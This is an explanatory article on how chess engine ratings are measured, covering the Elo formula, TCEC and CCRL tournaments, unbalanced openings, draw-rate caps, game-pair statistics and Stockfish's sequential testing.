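# Measuring playing strength far above human level with engine tournaments and self-play ratings

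## What a playing-strength rating measures

An Elo rating measures a player's strength in a two-sided game such as chess or Go. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed about ten years later. The title of grandmaster, the highest in chess, requires a FIDE rating of 2500. Magnus Carlsen holds the record of 2882, which he first reached in May 2014.

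Chess programs have ratings too. Stockfish, a free program written by volunteers, was rated about 3,650 on one of the standard lists in November 2026. The best programs became too strong for people to play on even terms about twenty years ago, and since then their ratings have come only from games against each other.

### What an engine does

An engine is a program that plays chess or a similar game. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* divides an engine into three parts: one encodes the board and lists the legal moves, one evaluates positions, and one searches. Evaluation turns a position into a number, traditionally in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350 and a rook for about 500, with adjustments for things like the safety of the king. To search, the engine tries a move, the replies to it and the answers to those replies, evaluates the positions at the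 ends of these lines, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a complete search soon becomes impractical. Engines therefore skip or shorten most lines, and according to Regan, good shortcuts bring the effective number of branches at each step below two.

For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. Stockfish switched to a neural network in 2020, and *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes the anticipation about what the network would add. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, learned its evaluation from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero. Two engines at the top of a rating list can therefore be related through their training data, even though they have different names.

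Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) briefly describes this method and uses it to train about 200 networks on the board game Hex. The network starts from random settings and suggests moves. A tree search built on those suggestions plays better than the network alone, so the network can learn from games the program plays against itself using the search. The improved network makes the next round of searching stronger, and the cycle repeats without any human games. On a 9×9 Hex board, Jones's fastest program reached perfect or nearly perfect play in about three hours on a single graphics card.

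### When engines passed people

In 1968 David Levy, an international master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when the program Chess 4.7 scored one and a half points against him in six games. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, under normal tournament conditions. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997.

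Matches between top players and engines stayed close for the next few years. Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with engines in 2003. Then engines quickly pulled ahead. Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading grandmasters, by 5½–½ in 2005, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion, 4–2. No reigning champion has since played a serious match on even terms against a leading engine. In 2009 a program running on a phone scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament against people.

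All this is based on very few games. Regan estimates that the notable human-computer games played under standard tournament conditions over about forty years number in the low hundreds, and that no major version of a program played more than a dozen of them.

Computers took longer to beat the best human players at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the era, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. In Hex, according to Jones, computers passed human players on large boards only in 2020.

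### Where engine ratings come from

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which began in 2010, runs seasons of league play on fast hardware with long thinking times. The top two engines of its highest division then play a 100-game superfinal.

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) come from a volunteer group founded in 2005, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Its members test a far wider range of programs and keep separate lists for different thinking times and chess variants. One list alone covered 808,907 games by 562 programs in February 2026 (CCRL, 2026).

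Developers also run their own matches, usually between a new version and the previous one, with far more games than any public event. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records a test run of 139,242 games for one change to Stockfish's code.

### From a rating gap to a score, and back

Elo pictured a player's performance as varying from game to game around a steady average. Nobody can observe performance directly, so the system infers it from results: whoever won must have performed better that day. If the variation follows a bell curve of the same width for everyone, then the gap between two averages fixes the expected score, meaning the average points per game that a player should get, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Most rating lists now use a slightly different curve, the logistic, because it is easier to work with. If D is the first player's rating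 minus the second's, the first player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating gap D | Expected score of the stronger player | Points for the weaker player in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 64% | 36 |
| 200 | 76% | 24 |
| 400 | 91% | 9 |
| 800 | 99% | 1 |

The ratio of the stronger player's expected points to the weaker player's is 10^(D/400), where D is the rating gap, so it is 10 at a gap of 400 and 100 at a gap of 800. The 400 in the formula is a convention. Regan explains that the American federation wanted a 200-point advantage to be worth about three quarters of the points, and 400 comes close to that.

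Running the formula backwards turns a match score into a rating gap. If s is the share of the points that a player won, then

D = 400 · log10(s/(1 − s))

Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41 in the superfinal of TCEC's season 29. That makes s = 0.59, the ratio 0.59/0.41 about 1.44, and D 63 points. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov converts to 58 points and Hydra's over Adams to 417, though six games are far too few to take either figure seriously. In the Stockfish test with 139,242 games, the new code won 36,650 and lost 36,248, which converts to about one point. The formula gives no value for a perfect score, because it would require dividing by zero. FIDE (2023) enters 800 "notionally" in such cases.

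The formula uses only the total score, so different mixes of wins, draws and losses can give the same rating difference. In 2018 Stockfish beat an engine called Houdini in another TCEC superfinal, also by 59 to 41, and both matches convert to 63 points. Stockfish won 20 games, drew 78 and lost 2 against Houdini, but won 41, drew 36 and lost 23 against Reckless. The Reckless match had fewer draws partly because the organisers now choose starting positions that favour one side.

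The curve is also only a model. FIDE still uses tables that descend from Elo's bell curve and give the favourite 92% at a gap of 400 points, where the logistic formula gives 91%. FIDE's older commentary, *Some comments on the Rating system*, calls the formula a close approximation to the tables, and in that range it is. At 800 points, however, the logistic formula gives the weaker player one point in 100, while the bell curve gives about one in 400. Real players do not follow either exactly. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found 836 human games in which the ratings differed by exactly 400 points, and the favourites scored 88.2%. Regan attributes a similar shortfall at 200 points to uncertainty in the ratings. These differences matter little for two engines 60 points apart, but a good deal for a claim about a gap of 800.

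### What the number leaves out

Only D appears in the formula, so ratings carry no information beyond their differences. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes a list for chess with shuffled starting positions, in which Stockfish 18 has a rating of 4093 and Halogen 16 has 3895. The gap of 198 gives Stockfish an expected score of 76%. Subtracting 4,000 from every rating on the list would leave the two engines with 93 and −105, but the gap and the expected score would stay the same. FIDE calls its own scale "an arbitrary one". Jones used this freedom to set perfect play at Hex to zero, which gave weaker players negative ratings. Somebody has to choose an anchor, which is a player or standard whose rating is fixed by decision, so that the other ratings can be set relative to it.

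Two ratings are therefore comparable only if games link the players, directly or through shared opponents. Players linked this way form a rating pool. In April 2018 the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 with FIDE and 2473 with the United States federation, and neither was more correct, because they came from different pools. With engines, the gap between two ratings can also change from list to list. On a second list in Banks's post, for a different set of shuffled positions, Stockfish 18 has 3829 and Halogen 16 has 3708. Different anchors could explain why both numbers are lower than on the first list, but not why the gap is 121 points instead of 198, which lowers Stockfish's predicted score from 76% to 67%. The starting positions and the mix of opponents differ between the lists, so even a rating gap describes two engines only under particular conditions.

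Comparing players through shared opponents works only if rating gaps add up. Suppose A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C. The model then puts A 400 above C and predicts that A will score 91% against C, whether or not they have ever met. In terms of expected-score ratios, 3.16 to 1 for A against B and for B against C must multiply to 10 to 1 for A against C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, point out that this is an assumption about the game that the data need not satisfy. They show that Elo can rank the second-best player first even when the results between every pair of players fit a single order.

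Engine ratings constantly rely on the assumption that rating differences can be added. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 on version 18. Adding the two gives 90 points, which predicts a score of 63% for version 19 against version 17, but only a match between those two versions would measure the actual score. Public rating lists depend on longer chains of comparisons. Under CCRL's guidelines, testers should avoid pairing engines more than about 400 points apart, so a 1,000-point difference between two programs on a list is normally the sum of many smaller gaps.

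No chain of games connects today's engines to today's human players. The rating formula predicts that Carlsen, at 2882, would score less than one point in a hundred games against a 3,700 engine, but this assumes that both ratings come from one pool. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. The only connection came from old calibrations against people who could still win or draw against the machines. Grandmasters now check their own moves with engines, so they are poorly placed to judge the engines' moves. If no person can judge the moves or win a game, it is unclear what a rating of 3,700 measures.

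## Choosing opponents, hardware, thinking time and starting positions

To rate an engine from games, the tester chooses the opponents, the computers, the time control (the thinking time each side gets for a game) and the starting positions. Each of these choices can change the rating even if the engine stays the same.

### Three ways of running the games

TCEC plays few games and gives the engines plenty of time for each. In the season 29 superfinal, each side had two hours plus 12 seconds per move. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports an average of 4 hours 22 minutes per game at the same time control. TCEC runs one game at a time, so a match of 100 such games takes about 18 days.

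TCEC's rules from around season 14, which began in 2018, list a server with 44 processor cores and a second machine with graphics cards for neural-network engines such as Leela. The organisers have upgraded since then, and Chessdom calls the season 28 hardware "levels above any other setup available publicly". Under the season 14 rules, engines may not use their own opening books or calculate during the opponent's turn. From move 35 on, a game is declared a draw if both engines' evaluations have stayed within 0.08 pawns of equality for five moves. This rule ended 44% of the games in the season 27 superfinal, so a good share of the results depend on the engines' own evaluations.

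CCRL's volunteers play far more games, on whatever computers they own. To make the results comparable, they adjust thinking times to a reference processor, Intel's i7-4770K, which came out in 2013. According to Banks, they base the adjustment on Stockfish 10's speed test. On a computer that runs Stockfish 10 twice as fast as the reference processor, 15 minutes for 40 moves would become seven and a half. The method is easy and sensible, but Stockfish 10 predates the engine's neural network, so a machine's speed on it may be a poor guide to its speed on current programs.

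Stefan Pohl, an independent tester, avoids the problem by using two identical laptops. For Pohl's *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (2026), every engine played 1,000 games against each of 15 others, with three minutes per side plus one second per move. Each engine ran on a single processor thread, and 26 games ran at once. At that pace, a new engine's 15,000 games take about three and a half days. Pohl stops a game when only five pieces are left, because a database then gives the perfect result, and lets all other games run to checkmate or a draw under the rules of chess.

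| | TCEC superfinal | CCRL | Pohl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | one other finalist | a wide range of engines | 15 leading engines |
| Games | 100 | 808,907 on one list (February 2026) | 120,000 (January 2026) |
| Time per side | 2 hours + 12 seconds per move | 15 minutes for 40 moves, or 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move, on the main list | 3 minutes + 1 second per move |
| Hardware | one very powerful shared system | volunteers' computers, with adjusted times | two identical laptops |

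### Opponents

An engine can do well against a whole field and badly against one member of it. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that Stockfish finished TCEC's top division in season 29 with 35 points and Reckless with 34. Stockfish then beat Reckless by 18 points in the superfinal. Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, pointed out that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the same division, yet Leela did not reach the final. In season 10 (2017), Stockfish missed the final without losing a game, because it had won too few games against weaker engines.

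An engine does well against weak opponents by beating them often, and against strong opponents by not losing. Pohl's list uses strong opponents, since he stops testing an engine that proves too weak for the top group.

Pohl thinks the number of opponents matters little. In January 2019 he had seven engines play each other and got the same order as CCRL and CEGT, another volunteer group, which had both tested nearly the same versions against many more opponents. But those seven engines were easy to rank, because 298 points separated the first from the last on CEGT's list, an average of about 50 points per place. On Pohl's January 2026 list, Reckless and an engine called Torch were third and fourth, five points apart, and a different set of opponents could well reverse the order of engines that close.

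Testers also have to decide how to handle related engines. TCEC's season 14 rules required a neural-network engine to have at least two unique parts out of three, which were the training code, the network and the program that runs it. In *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, Kovaci recorded games between two versions of the same engine as draws without playing them.

### Hardware and thinking time

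After the developers of Torch made their engine faster in February 2025, Pohl (2025) tested how many rating points the extra speed might add by giving the older version 30% more thinking time. Over the usual 15,000 games, its rating rose from 3796 to 3816. If every doubling of thinking time added the same number of points, this 20-point gain would correspond to about 53 points per doubling.

Twenty points is a large difference at this level. On Pohl's list, 22 points separate Stockfish 17.1, from March 2025, from a development version of January 2026. A 30% faster computer therefore raised Torch's rating by about as much as nine months of work raised Stockfish's. A CCRL tester whose adjustment favoured one engine by 30% would introduce an error of about the same size.

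Comparisons with Leela are even harder, because Leela needs graphics cards and Stockfish runs on ordinary processors. The rules of chess don't determine how much of each is fair, so the organisers have to decide. In the thread that Uski started, Graham Banks of CCRL compared Leela's allotment to "tying a rocket to a horse". CCRL's list for shuffled positions gives the graphics card model next to Leela's name, so readers can at least see which hardware it used.

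Pohl, relying on an experiment by Andreas Strangmüller, writes that longer thinking times and faster hardware raise the share of draws and shrink the rating gaps, even when both engines get the extra time or speed. The long thinking times and powerful hardware at TCEC produce excellent chess but make it harder to tell the engines apart.

### How draws limit the measured gap

According to TCEC's guide to its openings, close to 90% of long games between strong, evenly matched engines are drawn when they start from balanced positions. Draws remain common in short games. In 2016, Pohl had Stockfish 8 play itself 3,000 times from ordinary openings with little more than a minute per side, and 83% of the games were drawn.

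Suppose that the weaker of two engines can always draw a fraction d of the games, whatever its opponent does, and that it loses all the others. It gets half a point for each draw, so its share of the points is d/2. The stronger engine gets the rest, 1 − d/2. The ratio of the two shares is (2 − d)/d, and the formula that turns a score into a rating gap gives

D = 400 · log10((2 − d)/d)

No match between these two engines can be expected to show a larger gap than this, however well the stronger one plays.

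| Games the weaker engine can always draw | Highest expected score for the stronger engine | Largest rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 382 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |

When 90% of games are draws, an engine that wins all the rest is only 35 Elo points ahead of its opponent. Its programmers could improve it a great deal without increasing that lead, as long as the opponent can still draw 90% of the games. This cap applies only to two engines that play each other. A rating list can show larger gaps because it adds up the differences over a chain of opponents. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the cap approaches zero as the weaker engine gets closer to playing perfectly.

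TCEC's organisers also worry that luck could decide a superfinal. If 95 of the 100 games were draws, an engine could become champion by winning three games and losing two.

### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

The usual remedy is an unbalanced opening, a prescribed starting position that favours one side. The engines take over after the first moves, and the favoured one may or may not be able to win. Traditional engines put White ahead by 0.15 to 0.20 of a pawn in the normal starting position. TCEC's openings for League 1, its second-highest division, typically favour one side by 0.40 to 0.65 of a pawn, and those for the Premier Division above it by 0.50 to 0.80. For the superfinal, Jeroen Noomen picks 50 openings by hand, and some favour one side by more than a full pawn.

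In season 28, the draw rate fell from 64.0% in League 1 (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 league 1 statistics*, 2025) to 59.4% in the Premier Division (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 premier division statistics*, 2025) and 43% in the superfinal. Stronger engines and longer games should have raised the draw rate at each stage, but the openings more than offset this.

A single game from such a position would be unfair, so the engines play two games from it with the colours swapped, called a game pair. In a match that Pohl ran in 2022 between Stockfish and a close relative, with 20 minutes per side, White won 482 of 1,000 games and Black won one. Each engine played White in half the games, and the final score was 50.25% to 49.75%.

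A pair of games helps distinguish two engines only if one outscores the other. If the opening is too even, both games are drawn. If it is too one-sided, each engine wins once, and the pair is again tied. TCEC describes this as the main risk of its approach. Pohl's openings seem to be about midway between these extremes. Of the 60,000 pairs on his January 2026 list, 11,710 consisted of two draws and 11,619 of one win each. The remaining 61% had a winner.

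Unbalanced openings raise the cap on rating gaps but do not remove it. Black won only 0.8% of the games on Pohl's list. If Black never won, the best result in a game pair would be a win with White and a draw with Black. That scores 75%, which corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points. The limit was 35 points from balanced positions with 90% draws. A much stronger engine can exceed 191 by also winning games with Black. In early 2024, when the engines on Pohl's list differed more in strength, Black won 4.8% of the games.

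Sharp openings can also reduce draws without giving either side much of an advantage. In his January 2019 experiment, Pohl had the same seven engines play 2,100 games from each of eight sets of openings, with the same hardware and time control. One set, SALC, contains only positions in which the kings have castled to opposite sides and the queens are still on the board, which encourages attacks. Pohl built another, Drawkiller, specifically to avoid draws.

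| Set of openings | Draws | Gap between first and last engine |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish developers' 8-move set | 51.9% | 281 |
| HERT | 48.2% | 316 |
| Stockfish developers' 2-move set | 44.2% | 333 |
| Noomen's TCEC openings | 43.0% | 312 |
| SALC | 39.5% | 341 |
| Drawkiller | 27.0% | 448 |

The seven engines finished in the same order every time, but the gap between first and last grew by more than half from the top row to the bottom. This is stretching, where the conditions enlarge the differences between unchanged players. The stretching was uneven. Houdini was nine points ahead of another engine, Komodo, with the developers' 8-move set and 62 points ahead with Drawkiller. Some of that variation is chance, since each engine played only 600 games per set.

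### Three superfinals side by side

Chessdom lists the results of every superfinal that Stockfish has won. TCEC's latest complete league season, Season 29, ended in April 2026. TCEC has held shorter events since then, including a knockout cup in November 2026. Stockfish beat Leela in the cup final with five wins, 15 draws and four losses.

| Season | Opponent | Stockfish's wins, draws, losses | Score | Rating gap |
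|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela | +10 =81 −9 | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
| 19 (2020) | Leela | +18 =73 −9 | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | +41 =36 −23 | 59–41 | 63 |

The results in the last column depend on the openings as well as on Stockfish's strength relative to its rivals. The draw rate fell from 81% to 36% over the same period, mainly because the organisers chose more unbalanced openings. TCEC's guide to its openings still gives a target of 65 to 80% draws for the superfinal, but no superfinal since season 25 has had more than 52%. With 81 draws in season 14, Stockfish could have scored at most 59.5 points, and only by winning all 19 of the other games. In season 29, 64 games were decisive. The opponent and the hardware had also changed.

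Leaving out draws changes the comparison. Stockfish won 67% of the decisive games against Leela in season 19 and 64% against Reckless in season 29. This measure is no more reliable, because with unbalanced openings many wins go to whichever engine has the better position. Kovaci replayed the season 29 openings in fast games among eight engines, and after 936 games White had won 44% and Black 2%.

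Suppose the side with the better opening won every decisive game of the season 29 superfinal. Then Stockfish won 41 of the 50 games in which it had the advantage, and Reckless won 23 of its 50. Stockfish therefore drew 27 games from the worse side of the opening, and Reckless drew nine. That is a clear difference in skill, but we can't infer from it how the two would score from level positions, where most of their games would probably be draws.

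A similar thing may have happened within a single match. According to *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the scores in season 19 were still level at game 51. Neither engine changed after that, but Stockfish pulled away as the openings became more unbalanced. Fifty games leave a lot of room for luck, though, so this is weak evidence at best.

Kovaci's games ran on a single thread of an old desktop computer, with three minutes per side plus two seconds per move. In the first 40 games between Stockfish 18 and Reckless 0.9.0, Stockfish scored 24 points, or 60%. The 59% at TCEC came from different versions on much better hardware, with 40 times as much time on the clock at the start. The similarity between the scores may be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the openings had a large influence on the margin.

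### Do unbalanced openings distort the ranking?

The simpler version of this objection is that an opening with a large advantage decides the game by itself, so every engine ends up near 50%. Pohl answered this in 2017, when critics raised it against SALC. He had a version of Stockfish play 1,000 games against Komodo from ordinary openings and 1,000 from SALC positions. Stockfish scored 60.3% in the first match and 62.1% in the second, so its lead did not shrink.

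The more serious version of the objection is that attacking with an advantage, defending a bad position and outplaying an opponent from a level position may be different skills, and a list based on unbalanced openings mostly rewards the first two. Engines also have to play positions they would never have chosen. TCEC's organisers admit this and add that, during training, neural networks tend to neglect lines they evaluate as inferior, but they argue that a champion should be able to play anything. When they let leading engines choose their own openings in a 100-game test, 88% of the games fell into just five of the standard categories of chess openings.

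In August 2025, Pohl tested whether unbalanced openings distort rankings. He split the results of 16 engines into games with White, which always has the advantage in his openings, and games with Black, and ranked the engines on each half. The ranking from the Black games was identical to the full list. In the ranking from the White games, five engines moved by one or two places, and all five were already within 28 points of each other. Stockfish came first in both halves, with 93% of the possible points as White and 43% as Black. The lowest-ranked engine, Clover, scored 61% as White and 14% as Black. Pohl concluded that unbalanced openings cause no distortion compared with balanced ones.

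Pohl's test is good evidence that the engines that attack best also defend best. But all its games started from unbalanced positions, so it cannot show whether the same engines would lead from level ones. An engine that is especially good at unbalanced positions would do well in both attack and defence, and Pohl's method would not detect the specialization.

The experiment with eight sets of openings comes closer, since the engines finished in the same order with every set. But White scored between 52.5% and 56% in all eight, compared with 74% on Pohl's current list, so it did not include strongly unbalanced openings either. A conclusive test would have today's top engines play each other from both balanced and strongly unbalanced positions. The balanced half would need an enormous number of games because so many would be draws, which is why testers gave up balanced openings.

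### One engine, several ratings

Stockfish 18 has a different rating on every list.

| List | Kind of chess | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| CCRL Fischer Random (September 2026) | pieces on the back row shuffled | 4093 |
| CCRL Chess324 (September 2026) | shuffled, but kings and rooks on their usual squares | 3829 |
| CEGT (February 2026) | standard, 10 minutes + 5 seconds per move | 3612 |
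| Kovaci's replay (April 2026) | standard, 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 3021 |

The CEGT figure comes from Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, and is based on 2,800 games. The top and bottom rows differ by more than 1,000 points, mostly because the testers set their rating scales differently. Kovaci entered 2980 as Stockfish's starting rating, and the games added 41 points. Pohl fixes his scale by giving Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3854. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines this strong have no realistic human-style rating.

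Different anchors cannot explain why the order of the engines changes. Reckless is eight points ahead of Stockfish on the Fischer Random list and seven points behind on the Chess324 list, although both leads are small enough to be chance. The gaps between engines also do not all change in the same way. Halogen is much closer to Stockfish on the Chess324 list, but Dragon is 95 points behind Stockfish on both. If the Fischer Random list stretched every gap, Dragon would be further behind there too, so Halogen may just be worse at fully shuffled chess.

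In standard chess the gaps vary even more. CEGT rates Stockfish 18 only 42 points above the engine Quanticade 3.0, which predicts a 56% score for Stockfish. Pohl's list has the older Stockfish 17.1 179 points above the same version of Quanticade, which predicts 74%. The newer Stockfish's lead is less than a quarter of the older one's, though it should be larger. CEGT gives the engines more than three times as much thinking time, and its opponents and openings differ from Pohl's. Banks advises readers of CCRL's lists to look at several others as well, but the average of 42 and 179 would not describe any games the engines actually played.

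## Computing ratings and their margins of error

Some of the disagreement between rating lists is due to chance. If two engines played a second match on the same computers from the same openings, the score and the rating gap would be different. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100.

### What 100 games can settle

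In the season 29 superfinal, Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 against Reckless, which converts to a gap of 63 rating points. Stockfish averaged 0.59 points per game, and the results of single games (1, ½ or 0) had a standard deviation of 0.39. If the games were independent, the average of 100 of them would have a standard deviation of 0.39/√100, or 0.039. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times this amount on either side of the average, from 0.514 to 0.666 points per game. Converting both ends to rating points gives a gap of between 9 and 120.

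That is good evidence that Stockfish was the better engine under those conditions. If the two had been equally strong, Stockfish would have won by 18 points or more in only about one in 60 such matches. But the match gives only a rough estimate of how much better Stockfish was. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so getting it down to ±10 would take about 3,000 games. Reckless and Torch are five rating points apart on Pohl's list, and at this level of variability it would take about 11,000 games just to make the margin as small as that gap.

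Comparisons between matches are even less certain. Stockfish's lead was 31 Elo points in the season 19 superfinal, with a margin of ±35, so the apparent increase to 63 could easily be chance. When someone in Uski's thread asked whether Reckless was now better than Leela, Uri Blass replied that Leela had done better in its superfinals. Leela scored 42.5 points in its most recent match against Stockfish, and Reckless scored 41. That 1.5-point difference has a margin of about ten points, and Leela had faced an older Stockfish.

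The margin of error doesn't account for mistakes in setting up the match. TCEC had to restart the season 29 superfinal because Reckless was running too slowly, apparently after its developers switched to a new compiler. Users in Matovic's *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026) recorded that Stockfish outscored the slow version in five of the first seven game pairs and tied the other two, a rating lead of 130 points. After the restart, they recorded two wins for Stockfish and five ties in the first seven pairs, a lead of 50 points. More games with the slow version would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the inflated lead.

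### Why the two games of a pair belong together

The interval from 9 to 120 is too wide because the games were not independent. If an unbalanced opening helps Stockfish win one game, it is likely to help Reckless win the return game. The effect of the opening cancels within the pair, but a calculation that treats the games separately counts it as random variation in both games.

Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists the 50 games in the first half of the match, after which Stockfish led 28½–21½. Of the 25 pairs, Stockfish won eight and Reckless one. Another 11 pairs had one win for each engine, and five had two draws. Treating the games as independent gives a rating gap of 49 points and an interval from −26 to 129, which would leave it uncertain which engine was stronger. Using the 25 pair scores gives the same gap but an interval from about 13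 to 87. If pair scores varied as much in the second half as in the first, the interval for the whole match would be roughly 37 to 90.

A much larger test allows a more exact comparison. In September 2025, Next Chess Move, or NCM, played a development version of Stockfish against the older Stockfish 15 in 20,000 games, with 30 seconds per side plus 0.3 seconds per move. The newer version won 8,183, lost 2,260 and drew 9,557, for a score of 64.8% and a gap of 106 points. A pair of games has five possible scores:

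| Newer version's points from the pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 5 | 307 | 3,534 | 6,068 | 86 |

The scores of single games have a standard deviation of 0.330 points. If the games were independent, the average of two would have a standard deviation of 0.330/√2, or 0.233, but the pair counts give 0.142. Dividing 0.142 by the square root of 10,000 pairs and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.28 percentage points. Near a score of 65%, one percentage point is worth about 7.6 rating points, so the margin is ±2.1 rating points. Treating the games as independent would give ±3.5, and reaching ±2.1 on that assumption would take about 54,000 games.

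NCM split the games among five machines, so their results can be checked against each other. Each machine played about 4,000 games, and the results ranged from 104.4 to 107.6 points, which is within the ±4.7 margin of error for that many games. Smaller samples vary more. One batch of 500 games gave 95 points and another gave 116.

Stockfish's developers use the same five-way count. According to *Fishtest Mathematics*, it requires substantially less testing than counting wins, draws and losses, and the difference between the two calculations also shows how unbalanced the openings are. For NCM's games, the openings moved the expected score by about 26 percentage points in either direction, so the newer version should have scored about 91% from the better side and 39% from the worse side.

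The effect can occur without strongly unbalanced openings. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Michel Van den Bergh, a mathematician who worked out much of the statistics behind Stockfish's tests, reported a real and "quite strong" correlation in those tests when they used a set of two-move openings. He wondered whether the openings were responsible or whether closely related engines tend to repeat each other's games. Results from about 150 tests fitted the explanation that the openings were responsible.

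### Counting each pair as one result

Some testers go further and score each pair of games as a single result. An engine wins a pair by scoring 1½ or 2 points, and one point each is a draw. In NCM's test, the newer version won 6,154 pairs, drew 3,534 and lost 312, for a score of 79.2%. That converts to a rating gap of 232 ± 5.7 points, compared with 106 when the same games were scored individually.

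Pohl publishes his list in both forms, following a suggestion from Stockfish's maintainer, who found the five-way count a bit complicated. In the January 2026 edition, the first and last engines are 209 points apart on the ordinary list and 519 apart on the list that uses pairs as the unit. Pohl puts the margin of error at ±4 on the ordinary list and ±5.5 on the pair list. Because the gaps grow by more than the margin does, he concludes that the pair list is much more reliable.

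NCM's figures suggest otherwise. The fairest comparison is in percentage points, before the Elo formula bends the scale:

| How the 20,000 games are counted | Rating gap | Score above 50% | Margin on the score | Lead divided by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As independent games | 106 ± 3.5 | 14.8 | ±0.46 | 32 |
| By the five pair scores | 106 ± 2.1 | 14.8 | ±0.28 | 53 |
| Each pair as one result | 232 ± 5.7 | 29.2 | ±0.54 | 54 |

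Scoring by pairs is much better than treating the games as independent, but practically the same as using the five pair scores. If no pair ever ended 2–0, every decided pair would end 1½–½. Calling that 1–0 would exactly double both the winner's lead and the margin of error, leaving their ratio unchanged. In NCM's test, only 91 of the 10,000 pairs ended 2–0 either way, so rescoring could hardly add or remove any information.

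Pohl's two margins aren't comparable either. The ±4 is about what results from treating the games as independent. To get ±5.5, Pohl halves the error of 11 that his rating program, Ordo, prints next to Stockfish, but that figure already seems to be the margin on each side. It also includes the uncertainty of the anchor, as Ordo's errors do by default according to *Ordo 1.0.9 (new features for testers)*. His pair counts imply margins of about ±6 for Integral, in the middle of the list, and ±8 for Stockfish, at the top. For their ordinary ratings, the pairs give about ±3 and ±2. Rescoring therefore doubles the margin in the middle and more than triples it at the top, while the spread grows by a factor of two and a half. The gain in reliability came from taking the pairs into account, which Pohl could have done without changing the scale.

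John Kominek, who runs his own tests of the leading engines, replied to De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, that scoring by pairs is a reasonable way to raise the cap on rating gaps. If Black never wins, ordinary ratings cap the gap at 191 points, but an engine can still win every pair. However, scoring by pairs creates a second scale that looks just like the ordinary one. A reader who sees the newer Stockfish's lead of 232 points on the pair scale will expect it to have scored 79%, but it scored 65%.

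### Normalized Elo

Draws shrink the gap between two engines, but they also make the results steadier. Suppose one engine is five Elo points stronger than another, so it scores 50.72%. If the engines never draw, the standard deviation of a game's score is 0.5, and the margin of error takes about 18,600 games to shrink to the size of the lead. If 90% of the games are draws and the score is still 50.72%, the standard deviation falls to 0.158, and about 1,900 games are enough, roughly a tenth as many.

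Normalized Elo takes this into account by dividing the lead by its variability. With s for the score and σ for the standard deviation per game,

N = 347 · (s − ½)/σ

The factor 347, or 800/ln 10, makes N equal to the ordinary rating gap when the engines are close and never draw. In the example, the five-point lead has an N of 5 without draws and about 16 with 90% draws. For game pairs, σ is √2 times the standard deviation of the pair average. NCM's test then gives an N of 0.148/0.201 · 347, or about 256.

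According to Michel (2019), *Opening testing suites efficiency*, Van den Bergh posted the version for pairs in 2017. It gives testers a sensible way to choose openings. A set of openings that widens rating gaps is an improvement only if the gaps grow faster than the noise, and N measures the gaps relative to the noise. It is less useful for predicting results, because N alone doesn't determine the expected score.

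### Deciding when to stop

Most changes to a strong engine improve it very little. The 139,242-game Stockfish test mentioned earlier showed a lead of about one ordinary Elo point, with a margin of ±1.3 if the games are treated as independent. Even that many games could not rule out that the change had no effect.

If testers saved time by stopping as soon as the interval excluded zero, far more than 5% of worthless changes would pass at some point in a long test. Each check gives a worthless change another chance to look good by luck.

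Fishtest, the system that distributes Stockfish's tests among volunteers' computers, avoids this with a sequential test. The testers choose two values of normalized Elo, say 0 and 2. As results come in, the system compares how probable they would be if the true value were 2 with how probable they would be if it were 0. If the testers accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, the test ends when one value makes the results 19 times as probable as the other does. The change passes if that value is 2 and fails if it is 0.

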